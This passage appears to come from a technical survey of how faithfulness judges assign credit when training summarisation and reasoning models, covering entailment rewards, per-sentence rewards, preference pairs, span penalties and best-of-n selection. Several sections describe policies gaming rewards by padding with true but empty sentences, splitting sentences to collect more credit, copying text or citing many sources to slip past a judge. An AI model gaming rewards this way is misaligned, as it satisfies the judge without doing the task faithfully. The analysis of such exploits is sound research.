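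Blanks can also change the meaning of a summary. For example, an article might support the sentence "The mayor resigned, according to a rumour that proved false", but blanking the second half leaves a false report. If that report alone scores −3 and every other combination scores 0, the first half has a Shapley value of −1.5 and the second half has +1.5. The two values sum to zero, and at λ = 1 the first half's return is zero because the second half's reward cancels the penalty. At lower values of λ, some of the penalty remains, and the policy would learn to avoid openings that the rest of the sentence would make accurate.

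Short summaries would require a manageable number of classifications. A sentence divided into five phrases has 32 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values for the roughly 640,000 summaries in an RLEF run would take about 20 million classifier passes, compared with 16 million to score every prefix with the same classifier.

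## Can the judge say which part of a summary is wrong?

Attention shares and Shapley values are ways to estimate which words lowered a single score. A judge that checked each part of the summary separately would show directly which parts were wrong. RLEF's classifier doesn't check parts separately, which was a second reason Roit and colleagues rewarded only the last token.

But a finer judge doesn't have to change where the reward falls, because a developer can average its verdicts and pay the average at the end. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead gave a separate reward at the end of each sentence. How finely the text is judged and where the reward falls are separate choices, and each combination has been tried:

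| | One reward at the end | Rewards at several points |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole text | RLEF | Attention shares of one score (Chan and colleagues) |
| A verdict on each part | Average of sentence scores (Fabbri and colleagues) | A reward for each sentence (Wu and colleagues) |

### Judges that check smaller parts

#### Sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which is false. When an entailment classifier read the two whole texts, it gave the summary a probability of 0.91. They then ran the same classifier on all twelve pairs of one document sentence and one summary sentence:

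| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest score in each column measures how much support a summary sentence gets from the document sentence that best supports it, and the 0.04 shows which summary sentence is wrong. The simpler version of SummaC averages these three scores to get 0.67, and Fabbri and colleagues used this formula as a reward. The average doesn't show where the error is, so a developer who wanted to reward each sentence separately would keep the three scores.

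A column's highest score can be a single mistake by the classifier, so the other version of SummaC uses every score in the column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. On six collections of human-labelled summaries, this version had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points above earlier methods.

#### Grammatical relations

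A one-sentence summary has only one column, so SummaC can't locate an error inside it. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, judge smaller units, the grammatical relations that a parser finds between pairs of words. In the "storm" summary of the ferry article, "ferry" is the subject of "missed", "room" is the object of "flooded", and "storm" is the subject of "flooded". The article supports the first two relations but not the third.

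Their model reads the source and summary together once. For each relation between two words in the summary, it combines its representations of the words with the type of relation, and returns the probability that the source entails the relation. Labelling relations by hand is difficult, so they generated the training labels automatically from paraphrases. They labelled relations in a good paraphrase as entailed, and most new relations in a paraphrasing model's worst attempts as not entailed. These labels matched manual ones 82% of the time. On relations held out from training, the best model agreed with the automatic labels 88.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for always answering "entailed".

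By their definition, one unsupported relation makes a sentence unfaithful. But scoring a sentence by its lowest-scoring relation was very unstable, so they averaged the scores instead. If we ignore words such as "the" and "its", seven of the eight relations in the "storm" summary are supported, so even a perfect judge would give it an average of 0.88. The individual scores are more useful for training than the average, and the model can also compute them for unfinished text.

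#### Questions

Question-based judges such as Q² also show where an error is, because each question comes from a particular span of the summary. In the "storm" summary, a developer could apply the penalty to the words "a storm".

Some of these judges also measure what the summary leaves out by generating questions from the document and checking whether the summary answers them, as Laban and colleagues describe.

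#### Claims

A language model can also split the summary into short claims and check each one. "A storm flooded the engine room on Monday" contains three: the engine room flooded, it happened on Monday, and a storm caused it. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) evaluates summaries this way, using GPT-4.1 to classify each claim as supported, neutral or contradicted.

This shows which claim is wrong but not which words in the summary are wrong. The claims are newly written sentences, so a developer who wanted to reward individual tokens would also have to match each claim to the summary's words.

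#### What they cost

The table estimates the number of model calls needed to judge a three-sentence summary of a 20-sentence article, assuming the summary contains six claims or prompts six questions.

| Judge | Calls |
|---|---|
| Whole summary | 1 |
| Sentence pairs | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| Grammatical relations | 1, plus a parser |
| Questions | 25 (1 to select the spans, 6 to write questions, 12 to answer them from both texts, 6 to compare answers) |
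| Claims | 7 (1 to split the summary, 6 to check claims) |

The calls differ in size. A sentence-pair call reads only two sentences, while a claim check reads the whole article.

A capable model can also judge every part in one call. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) compared this with one call per part, using reasoning steps that should follow from a source text. Gemma-4-31B detected unfaithful steps better when it labelled all the steps at once, with an F1 score of 77.5 against 67.3 with one call per step. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well both ways (74.6 and 75.6). Judging each part therefore need not require many more calls than a single verdict, though the model has to write a longer answer.

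### One false sentence under different rewards

Consider this summary of the ferry article:

> The operator cancelled all of Monday's crossings. A storm had flooded the engine room. The ferry should return on Thursday.

Suppose a perfect judge gives +1 to a supported text and −1 to an unsupported one. The table shows the credit each sentence's words receive, with λ = 1 and no baseline.

| Reward | "The operator…" | "A storm…" | "The ferry…" |
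|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, at the end | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average of three verdicts, at the end | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Each verdict at the end of its sentence | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each verdict only on the words of its sentence | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Neither of the rewards given at the end of the summary separates the false sentence from the true ones. Rewards at the end of each sentence do, but the "storm" sentence has a return of zero instead of −1 because its return includes the reward for the true sentence after it. A good critic would correct this by subtracting the reward it predicts for the rest of the summary.

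Among methods without a critic, limiting each verdict to its own sentence separates credit most cleanly, but it doesn't account for how one sentence affects the next. If the first sentence had ended "for an unusual reason", the policy would have been more likely to invent a reason in the next sentence, and the first would still have received full credit.

The choice of reward also affects which changes pay off:

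| Change to the summary | One verdict | Average | Sum of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Remove the "storm" sentence | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Correct the "storm" sentence | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Keep it and add "There were no injuries." | −1 | +0.5 | +2 |

Only the sum rewards correcting the false sentence more than deleting it, which would counteract the tendency of entailment rewards to shorten summaries. But the sum also rewards padding, because adding a true sentence raises it as much as deleting the false one. Averaging has a weaker form of this flaw, because each added true sentence reduces the error's effect on the average.

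Applying potential-based shaping after each sentence avoids both effects, because the total reward depends only on the final verdict. But a strict verdict can't fall any further after the first error, so a second false sentence would add no penalty.

### Training with a reward for each sentence

#### Toxicity and long answers

The cleanest comparison concerns toxicity, not faithfulness. Wu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue prompts that tend to produce offensive text, for up to 48 tokens. They used Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, to compute rewards in two ways. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused.

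Because the intermediate scores cancel, the two methods give the same total apart from a constant. The highest toxicity among four outputs per prompt, averaged over the prompts, was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text was also more natural with sentence rewards, as measured by a larger language model.

Changing when the judge ran and where the reward was applied produced a large gain for texts of only a few sentences. But Perspective provided both the reward and the final measurement, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its mistakes. Toxicity is easier than entailment to judge in unfinished text, since an insult usually remains an insult whatever follows.

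Their other experiment tested something closer to faithfulness. A T5 model with under a billion parameters answered questions from supplied passages, and people marked the errors in its answers. Three reward models were trained on these marks. One gave +1 or −1 for the relevance of each part of a sentence, another did the same for the factual accuracy of each sentence, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer. For comparison, another policy received a single reward at the end of each answer, from a model trained on people's preferences between answers.

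The accuracy model accepted 81.6% of sentences from the finer-reward policy, which it had helped train, 78.1% from the preference-trained policy and 74.9% from the starting model. Human annotators also found fewer factual errors in the finer-reward policy's answers. But when they compared overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the finer-reward policy's answer in 61 cases and the preference-trained policy's in 49, a gap that could be due to chance.

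The comparison can't show how much the position of the reward mattered, because the judges differed too. The preference model matched people's choices on only 57.2% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own comparisons. The three reward models added only about 1% to the training time.

Rewarding each accurate sentence also encouraged padding. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied heavily from the passages, as one would expect when every accurate sentence adds +1 to the reward.

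#### Reasoning sentences

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models that reason step by step before answering questions about a passage. Their method, FaithRL, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage using HHEM-2.1, a classifier of factual consistency. If the final answer is right, each word gets a reward of +1 if its sentence is supported and −1 if it isn't. If the answer is wrong, every word gets −1.

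The models exploited this by writing sentences that were true but added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore penalised any supported sentence that closely resembled an earlier one, and increased the penalty each time the model repeated the same point.

FaithRL also changes how the models produce samples. When the classifier rejects a sentence, the model goes back to the point just before it and writes a new continuation. The two solutions share a beginning, so the update can compare their endings directly. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five sets of questions.

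| Training | Faithful answers (%) | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Reward for the answer only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FaithRL without new continuations | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for empty sentences | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Full FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |

Without the new continuations, sentence rewards made answers only one point more faithful than no training, and ten points less faithful than rewarding the answer alone. Much of FaithRL's benefit therefore seems to depend on comparing different endings to the same text. The penalty for empty sentences had a small effect on these scores.

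These figures measure the final answers, but the sentence rewards applied to the reasoning, which did improve. On one set of questions, among solutions with correct answers, full FaithRL reduced the share of unsupported reasoning sentences from 21.0% to 7.5%.

For Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding only the answer lowered the share of faithful answers from 90.1% to 81.8%, while FaithRL raised it to 91.5%. FaithRL took 29.3 GPU-hours on this model, compared with 35.6 for the answer-only reward, even though it had to judge every sentence. The model generated about an eighth as many tokens with FaithRL.

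### Fine verdicts combined into one reward

Several recent systems judge each part of a text but still give one reward for the whole. Their results are evidence about the judge, but they don't show what would happen if each sentence received its own reward.

#### Reasoning steps and medical claims

In the *GRACE* experiments, Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to label reasoning steps as faithful or unfaithful, then used it to train Qwen3 models on questions that required either combining facts from several passages or making deductions from one. They averaged the labels, added the average to a score for the final answer, and gave GRPO the total. Every token in a response therefore received the same advantage, so the experiments did not test separate rewards for each step. The table shows the percentage of steps that a separate, larger model judged faithful.

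| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, rewarding only the answer made the reasoning less faithful, and adding the average of the step labels more than reversed this. The larger models gained only one to three points over the answer-only reward. The reward was applied in the same place in every case, so the gains came from judging the steps rather than from changing where the reward was applied.

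Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, found a similar problem in medicine and used a stricter reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model searches medical sources, lists the claims that support its answer, and cites retrieved text for each. An entailment classifier compares each claim with the texts cited for it and keeps the highest score. The reward includes the average score only if every claim scores above 0.7. Otherwise, the model gets a penalty and no credit for a correct answer.

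| Training | Fabricated claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 16.5% | 69.6% |
| Reward for the answer only | 31.8% | 74.6% |
| Full reward | 4.7% | 75.1% |
| Full reward, but correct answers always earn credit | 12.8% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.5, which had no role in training, judged whether each claim was fabricated, meaning that it had no citation or that its citations didn't support it. With the answer-only reward, the model learned to answer from memory and add citations that didn't support its claims. The full reward nearly eliminated this without lowering accuracy, although the model still received only one number for each attempt.

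The full reward resembles RLEF's in that one bad claim makes the whole text fail. A model learns little from such a strict rule if every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues reduced that risk by starting from a model trained on examples that had passed a faithfulness check.

#### Two systems that do train summarisers

In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the history of an AI agent's work, so that the agent can continue without rereading all of it. During training, they hid half the blocks of the history and had another model reconstruct them with the help of the summary. A judge then scored each reconstructed block for accuracy and completeness. Each summary received a single reward, which was the average of these scores minus a penalty for length.

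This measures how much information the summary preserves. It doesn't check the summary's own claims, so an invented detail is penalised only if it leads to a mistake in a hidden block. An agent using these summaries solved 59% of a set of software-engineering tasks, compared with 51% when it used summaries from the same model before training and 63% when it had the full history.

Unlike most systems here, *MaxIM* gives many rewards, but each one depends on the whole summary. Its summariser reads a scientific paper in pieces and rewrites a short summary after each one. A critic rewards each rewrite by how much the summary raises the probability of the right answers to questions about the paper, and by how much the previous summary and the new piece raise the probability of the summary itself. The second part discourages unsupported claims, since the text does not make them more likely. At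 the end, another model answers questions using only the final summary, and its score is a further reward.

The final score, which deducts points for wrong guesses, was 66.4% with these extra rewards and 54.4% with the final reward alone. But unlike potential-based shaping, the extra rewards change the training objective, and keeping them throughout training gave only 57.1%. Phasing them out around the middle of training gave the best result.

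The effect on faithfulness was mixed. In a separate experiment on summaries of conversations, contradicted claims fell from 7.0% to 4.3%. On scientific papers, they rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, although the summaries also contained more supported claims.

Apart from SumOne and MaxIM, all the training experiments in this section used question answering, reasoning or toxicity tasks. None of them trained a summariser by rewarding each sentence according to its own entailment verdict, which would directly test whether RLEF should change for longer summaries.

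### Problems with judging parts separately

#### Sentences depend on one another

Two true sentences can be misleading together. Suppose the ferry article also mentioned an unrelated storm the week before the flood. The summary "A storm hit the bay. The Skelby ferry's engine room flooded" would pass a sentence-by-sentence check, even though many readers would assume the storm caused the flood. A judge that reads the whole summary could at least detect this.

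Like Fabbri and colleagues' reward, MedAgent-R1 scores a claim against one text at a time, so it can also make the opposite error and reject a claim that follows only from two texts together. Missing context is an even bigger problem when the judge scores grammatical relations. If an article reports that the mayor denied that the treasurer had resigned, "treasurer" is the subject of "resigned" in both the article and the false summary "The treasurer resigned". Goyal and Durrett checked their automatic labels by hand and found that most of the relations wrongly labelled as entailed were exact matches like this in the wrong context.

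One solution is to show the judge the whole text but ask for a verdict on each part, as *GRACE* does. The judge then sees each part in context, but a text can still contain a mistake and then correct it. In one example from *GRACE*, a model misreads a passage about the sale of a faulty bicycle as a case of fraud, then notices in the next step that the seller hadn't known about the fault. The judge is right to reject the first step, but a policy trained on such verdicts could also learn to avoid sentences that point out earlier errors.

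#### The policy can influence the split

Parts smaller than a sentence are harder to define. Wu and colleagues split sentences at commas and semicolons to judge relevance, which can leave fragments that make little sense alone. Their annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the factual reward for whole sentences.

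During training, the policy also controls where its sentences end. If each true sentence earns +1, the policy can double its reward by turning "The operator cancelled all six crossings and took passengers round the bay by bus" into two sentences. It can also put several made-up claims into one sentence and receive only one −1. Scoring each claim instead of each sentence would make both tricks less effective, as long as the model that extracts the claims produced the same ones however the policy divided them into sentences.

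#### More verdicts mean more mistakes

If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of each other, a text with ten supported claims has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Under a rule like MedAgent-R1's, one false alarm removes the reward for the whole text. Rewarding each claim separately limits the damage to that claim, which is an advantage even when the judge is unreliable.

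Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because the policy can learn to exploit them. Wu and colleagues' accuracy model often made mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passage instead of copying it. If the accuracy model rejects many faithful paraphrases, the policy can raise its reward by copying more. In MedAgent-R1, a claim needs support from only one of its citations, so a model could retrieve many texts and cite all of them for every claim to raise the chance that one passes. Chen and colleagues added a small penalty for each search to discourage this, and without the penalty fabrication rose from 4.7% to 5.8%.

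## Can an entailment judge help without reinforcement learning?

RLEF easily beat the two baselines that didn't use reinforcement learning, which used the classifier to filter or label the training references. Other methods that avoid policy gradients do much better than these baselines, mostly because, like RLEF, they judge summaries that a model wrote. Some turn the verdicts into rankings, pairs or penalties for particular words, while others use them to choose among finished summaries without any training. None of them needs a critic. Most still judge the whole text at once, but they can compare summaries that differ in only a few words, which narrows down where the error is.

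### Ranking the summariser's own candidates

Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, trained a 500-million-parameter T5 with a method they call SLiC-NLI. It starts from a summariser already trained on references and has three steps:

1. The summariser writes several candidate summaries of each training article.
2. An entailment classifier of the same kind as RLEF's scores every candidate.
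3. Training takes random pairs of candidates and makes the one with the higher entailment score more probable than the other.

For a better candidate y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; c - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

Once the better summary leads by the margin c, the pair has no further effect. A separate penalty keeps the model's token probabilities on the reference summaries close to their starting values. The candidates and their scores stay fixed throughout training.

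These are the results on XSum, with human ratings of 100 articles:

| Model | Entailed (classifier) | ROUGE-1 | Length | Factual (people) | Quality, 1–5 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.5 | 44.0 | 17.8 | 67% | 2.96 |
| SLiC-NLI | 80.0 | 38.2 | 18.6 | 85% | 3.43 |
| SLiC-NLI with length term | 74.2 | 40.1 | 15.7 | 82% | 3.21 |
| References | – | – | – | 60% | 2.94 |

The 85% isn't comparable with the 56.6% for RLEF<sub>L</sub>, because these raters were far more lenient. They accepted 60% of the references, while RLEF's raters accepted 23.6%.

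SLiC-NLI made summaries longer, whereas RLEF made them shorter. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, the average length rose from 18.6 to 30.0. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of repeated tokens rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. A summary that repeats a supported sentence is still entailed, so the repetition shouldn't lower the classifier's score. Training a model with a single entailment judgement on the whole summary therefore doesn't always make its summaries shorter.

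The length term multiplies each candidate's log-probability by a factor that is 1 when the candidate is as long as the reference and 0 when it is twice as long, which weakens the push towards long winners. The term cut repetition on CNN/DailyMail to 6.1%, but on XSum it made summaries shorter than before training.

### What a pair can locate

The ranking loss compares whole summaries, but it doesn't treat all their words alike. While a pair is active, training moves the model in the direction

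$$\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the terms for a shared opening cancel, as they do in RLOO when samples happen to begin with the same words. With pairs, a developer can deliberately give both summaries the same opening. The "flood" and "storm" summaries of the ferry article share their first nine words, so the update acts only on the words from the tenth onwards.

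But if the "storm" summary is paired with "Flooding kept a passenger boat from sailing at the start of the week", the two differ from the first word, so training pushes down the probability of every word in the "storm" summary. Assigning credit to the right words now depends on how the pairs are chosen rather than on the update.

### Preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is now a common way to train on pairs. Its loss is

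$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a weight. The bracket measures how much more the faithful summary's probability has risen in training than the unfaithful one's, relative to the anchor model. Any opening the two summaries share cancels out here too. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall while both summaries become less probable, provided the unfaithful one's probability falls faster.

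#### Pairs that differ a little or a lot

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested how similar the two summaries in a preference pair should be. They trained BART, a 406-million-parameter summariser, on pairs of its own XSum summaries. One summary was always the top result of beam search, and the other came from one of three sources. Two automatic judges labelled each pair: SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity between the summary and the document. Ye and colleagues dropped the pairs on which the judges disagreed, about 29% for this model.

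For comparison, they report results for an earlier rule that always labels the top beam-search summary as better. The table shows AlignScore, a separate measure of faithfulness, which was 61.9 before training.

| Other summary in the pair | Similarity | Labels from judges | Labels from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second result of beam search | 0.94 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Most probable word at each step | 0.83 | 86.1 | 36.3 |
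| Random sample | 0.35 | 72.0 | 66.4 |

Near-identical pairs worked best, but only with good labels. That makes sense because the top beam search result is barely more faithful than the second on average, so a rule that always prefers it must often be wrong.

The experiment doesn't prove that similarity helped. Random samples had an average AlignScore of only 19.2, so most of those pairs contrasted a reasonable summary with a very bad one. BART may have learned little from them because it already avoided such summaries. With SummaC as the only judge, training on the closest pairs still raised AlignScore to 79.7, so an entailment judge alone was enough for most of the gain.

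Stronger starting models gained much less. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 went from 86.1 to 88.7. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new model's summaries to the starting model's for overall quality only 42% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that the preferred summaries contained more detail, while their own models had dropped some detail to avoid mistakes.

Pair selection can counter this. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes a method for clinical summaries that checks each candidate's claims against the patient's records. The method accepts a pair only if one candidate scores clearly better and the two make a similar number of claims, so a summary can't be preferred just for saying less.

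#### Pairs with planted errors

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made unfaithful summaries instead of looking for them. They took a reference summary, had a language model replace its names and other specifics with false ones, and then had some sentences paraphrased with unsupported additions. The reference is the preferred summary in each pair and the damaged copy is the rejected one, so no judge has to label them. The table shows the share of statements that GPT-4o found supported in summaries from Qwen2.5 models:

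| Parameters | Before training | Imitation of references | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO improved on imitation by a few points for the two small models but not for the larger ones. Perhaps the larger models no longer made the kind of mistake that the damaged copies contained.

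Training worked better with subtle damage than with heavy damage. The smallest model scored 0.77 with false specifics plus light additions, and 0.71 when the additions were heavy. Using three damaged copies of each reference instead of one also lowered the score, to 0.73 or 0.74.

The method depends on faithful references. On XSum, where most references contain unsupported claims, it would often teach the model to prefer summaries with invented details. It also discards the developer's knowledge of exactly which words are false, because DPO receives only two whole texts.

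### Penalising the marked words

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every unsupported span. It marked no spans in 64,219 summaries and at least one in 47,678. The models learned to imitate the unmarked summaries. In the others, training penalised only the marked words, which removes the credit problem to the extent that GPT-4o's marks are right.

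When XSum summaries from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had marked spans, those spans covered 11.6% of the tokens on average, so a penalty on the whole text would have applied mostly to harmless words.

Two of the penalties act directly on a marked word's probability p. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training loss and minimises log p, while unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p). The push on the model's raw score for the word is proportional to 1 − p for gradient ascent and to p for unlikelihood. As p falls towards zero, the push therefore grows under gradient ascent and almost vanishes under unlikelihood. When "storm" has a probability of 0.3, the pushes are 0.7 and 0.3. When its probability is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.01.

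This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only when the unfaithful summaries had a weight of 0.01. Higher weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text, while unlikelihood still worked at 0.7. Reinforcement learning limits this problem because a policy that rarely writes "storm" is rarely penalised for it. With a fixed set of bad summaries, training keeps penalising the word even after the model has become unlikely to write it.

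A third method, task vector negation, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unfaithful summaries and subtracts the resulting change in its weights. The table shows GPT-4o's consistency ratings, out of 5, on SAMSum:

| Model | Clean summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

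The gains are modest, and GPT-4o both marked the training data and rated the results. AlignScore also rose in all six cases, by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues did not test DPO or a version that penalised the whole unfaithful summary, so the value of knowing the exact unfaithful words is still unmeasured.

### Choosing instead of training

The simplest way to use a judge is to leave the summariser unchanged. The summariser writes n summaries, the judge scores them, and the reader gets the highest-scoring one. This idea is older than RLEF: *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes work that reranked CNN/DailyMail summaries by the entailment scores of their sentences.

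Best-of-n selection is closely related to RLEF's objective. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived the probability that a given summary wins. If identical samples are rare, it is approximately

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \approx n\, \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\, q(y)^{\,n-1}$$

where q(y) is the share of the model's summaries that score no higher than y. RLEF's ideal policy has the same form, with the entailment probability in place of q and a power of 9 or 4 in place of n − 1. Best-of-10 and best-of-5 therefore apply the same powers, but to a summary's rank. An entailment probability of 0.95 beats 0.94 as surely as it beats 0.05.

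Selection avoids the credit problem because it doesn't require working out which word was wrong. But it can only choose from summaries the model writes. If the summariser picks "storm" 40% of the time, five samples will all contain it only about 1% of the time. If it picks "storm" 99% of the time, even ten samples will include a "flood" only about 10% of the time.

Selection also requires new verdicts for every article. With 16 candidates per article, it uses as many verdicts on 40,000 articles as RLEF used in a whole training run.

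In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) chose among 16 candidate summaries with FENICE and FIZZ, two judges that split a summary into facts and check each against the source. On XSum, choosing by either judge raised the other's score, although the two work in similar ways. Choosing by FENICE raised the FIZZ score from 16.9 to 28.8, and choosing by FIZZ raised the FENICE score from 45.7 to 64.7.

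They also tried a consensus score, which is a candidate's average agreement with 64 other summaries of the same article on an entailment-based measure. This can remove an unusual error, but it favours an error that most of the summaries share, such as wrongly blaming a storm. Combining consensus with FENICE gave a FIZZ score of 27.8, slightly below FENICE alone. On 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, people rated the combined method's factuality at 4.87 out of 5, against 4.79 without selection, a difference too small to show that either is better.

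#### Searching while writing

Beam search can use an entailment judge to choose among partial summaries. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) completed each partial summary before scoring it. On 50 articles, human ratings of faithfulness rose only from 3.37 to 3.48 out of 5.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, applied a more elaborate search to question answering. Their system builds a tree of partial answers, scores their continuations, and searches the promising branches more. The reward is much like Fabbri and colleagues' sentence average, with the retrieved evidence as the premise and a heavy penalty for contradictions. The search assigns credit to partial answers by trying out continuations, much as Kazemnejad and colleagues did in training, but it doesn't update the model, so it starts again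 with each question.

Adding only the search to a standard system raised the share of citations that supported their claims from 0.52 to 0.82 and cut the contradiction rate from 0.15 to 0.06. The same entailment classifier guided the search and measured these results. Exact matches with the correct answer, which are counted without the classifier, also rose, from 25.8% to 31.2%. The search makes every answer take longer to produce.

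### Costs and comparisons with reinforcement learning

| Method | New samples during training | Use of the judge | References, beyond training the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEF | Yes | Every sampled summary | None |
| SLiC-NLI | No | Every candidate, once | For the penalty and length term |
| DPO on the model's own summaries | No | Every candidate, once | None |
| DPO on planted errors | No | None | Faithful ones |
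| Span-level fine-tuning | No | Marks each summary once | None |
| Best-of-n and guided search | No training | Several times per article or question, at every use | None |

Working from fixed candidates can take more verdicts than reinforcement learning. Fifteen candidates for each of XSum's 204,000 training articles would need about 3 million verdicts, nearly five times as many as one RLEF run. But a developer can reuse those verdicts to try different settings, whereas each of RLEF's 24 runs needed new ones. Fixed candidates show only the mistakes the model made before training, though, and it may develop others, such as repetition.

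Direct comparisons with an entailment reward are scarce. Zablotskaia and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning among their baselines, but their paper and the RLEF paper both tested CLIFF on XSum. SLiC-NLI scored 24 points higher than CLIFF on entailment, and the small RLEF model scored 12 points higher. These gaps are weak evidence of which method is better, because SLiC-NLI used a model more than twice as large and CLIFF's score differed by 12 points between the two papers.

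Ye and colleagues used metric scores directly as rewards in early experiments. Unless both the summariser and the judge were large, training often destroyed abilities the summariser already had. They never saw this with DPO, but they did not report a full comparison.

The closest match is an XSum experiment by Sessa and colleagues, who used the same kind of classifier as RLEF and trained T5 summarisers towards the best-of-8 distribution. One version only imitated the winning summaries, another used a policy gradient with a reward based on each summary's rank, and a third mixed the two. The classifier ranked summaries from imitation alone lower than those from the other versions, and the mixture did about as well as the policy gradient. The comparison favours reinforcement learning over imitation, but it didn't include SLiC-NLI or DPO, which, unlike imitation, also use the losing summaries.
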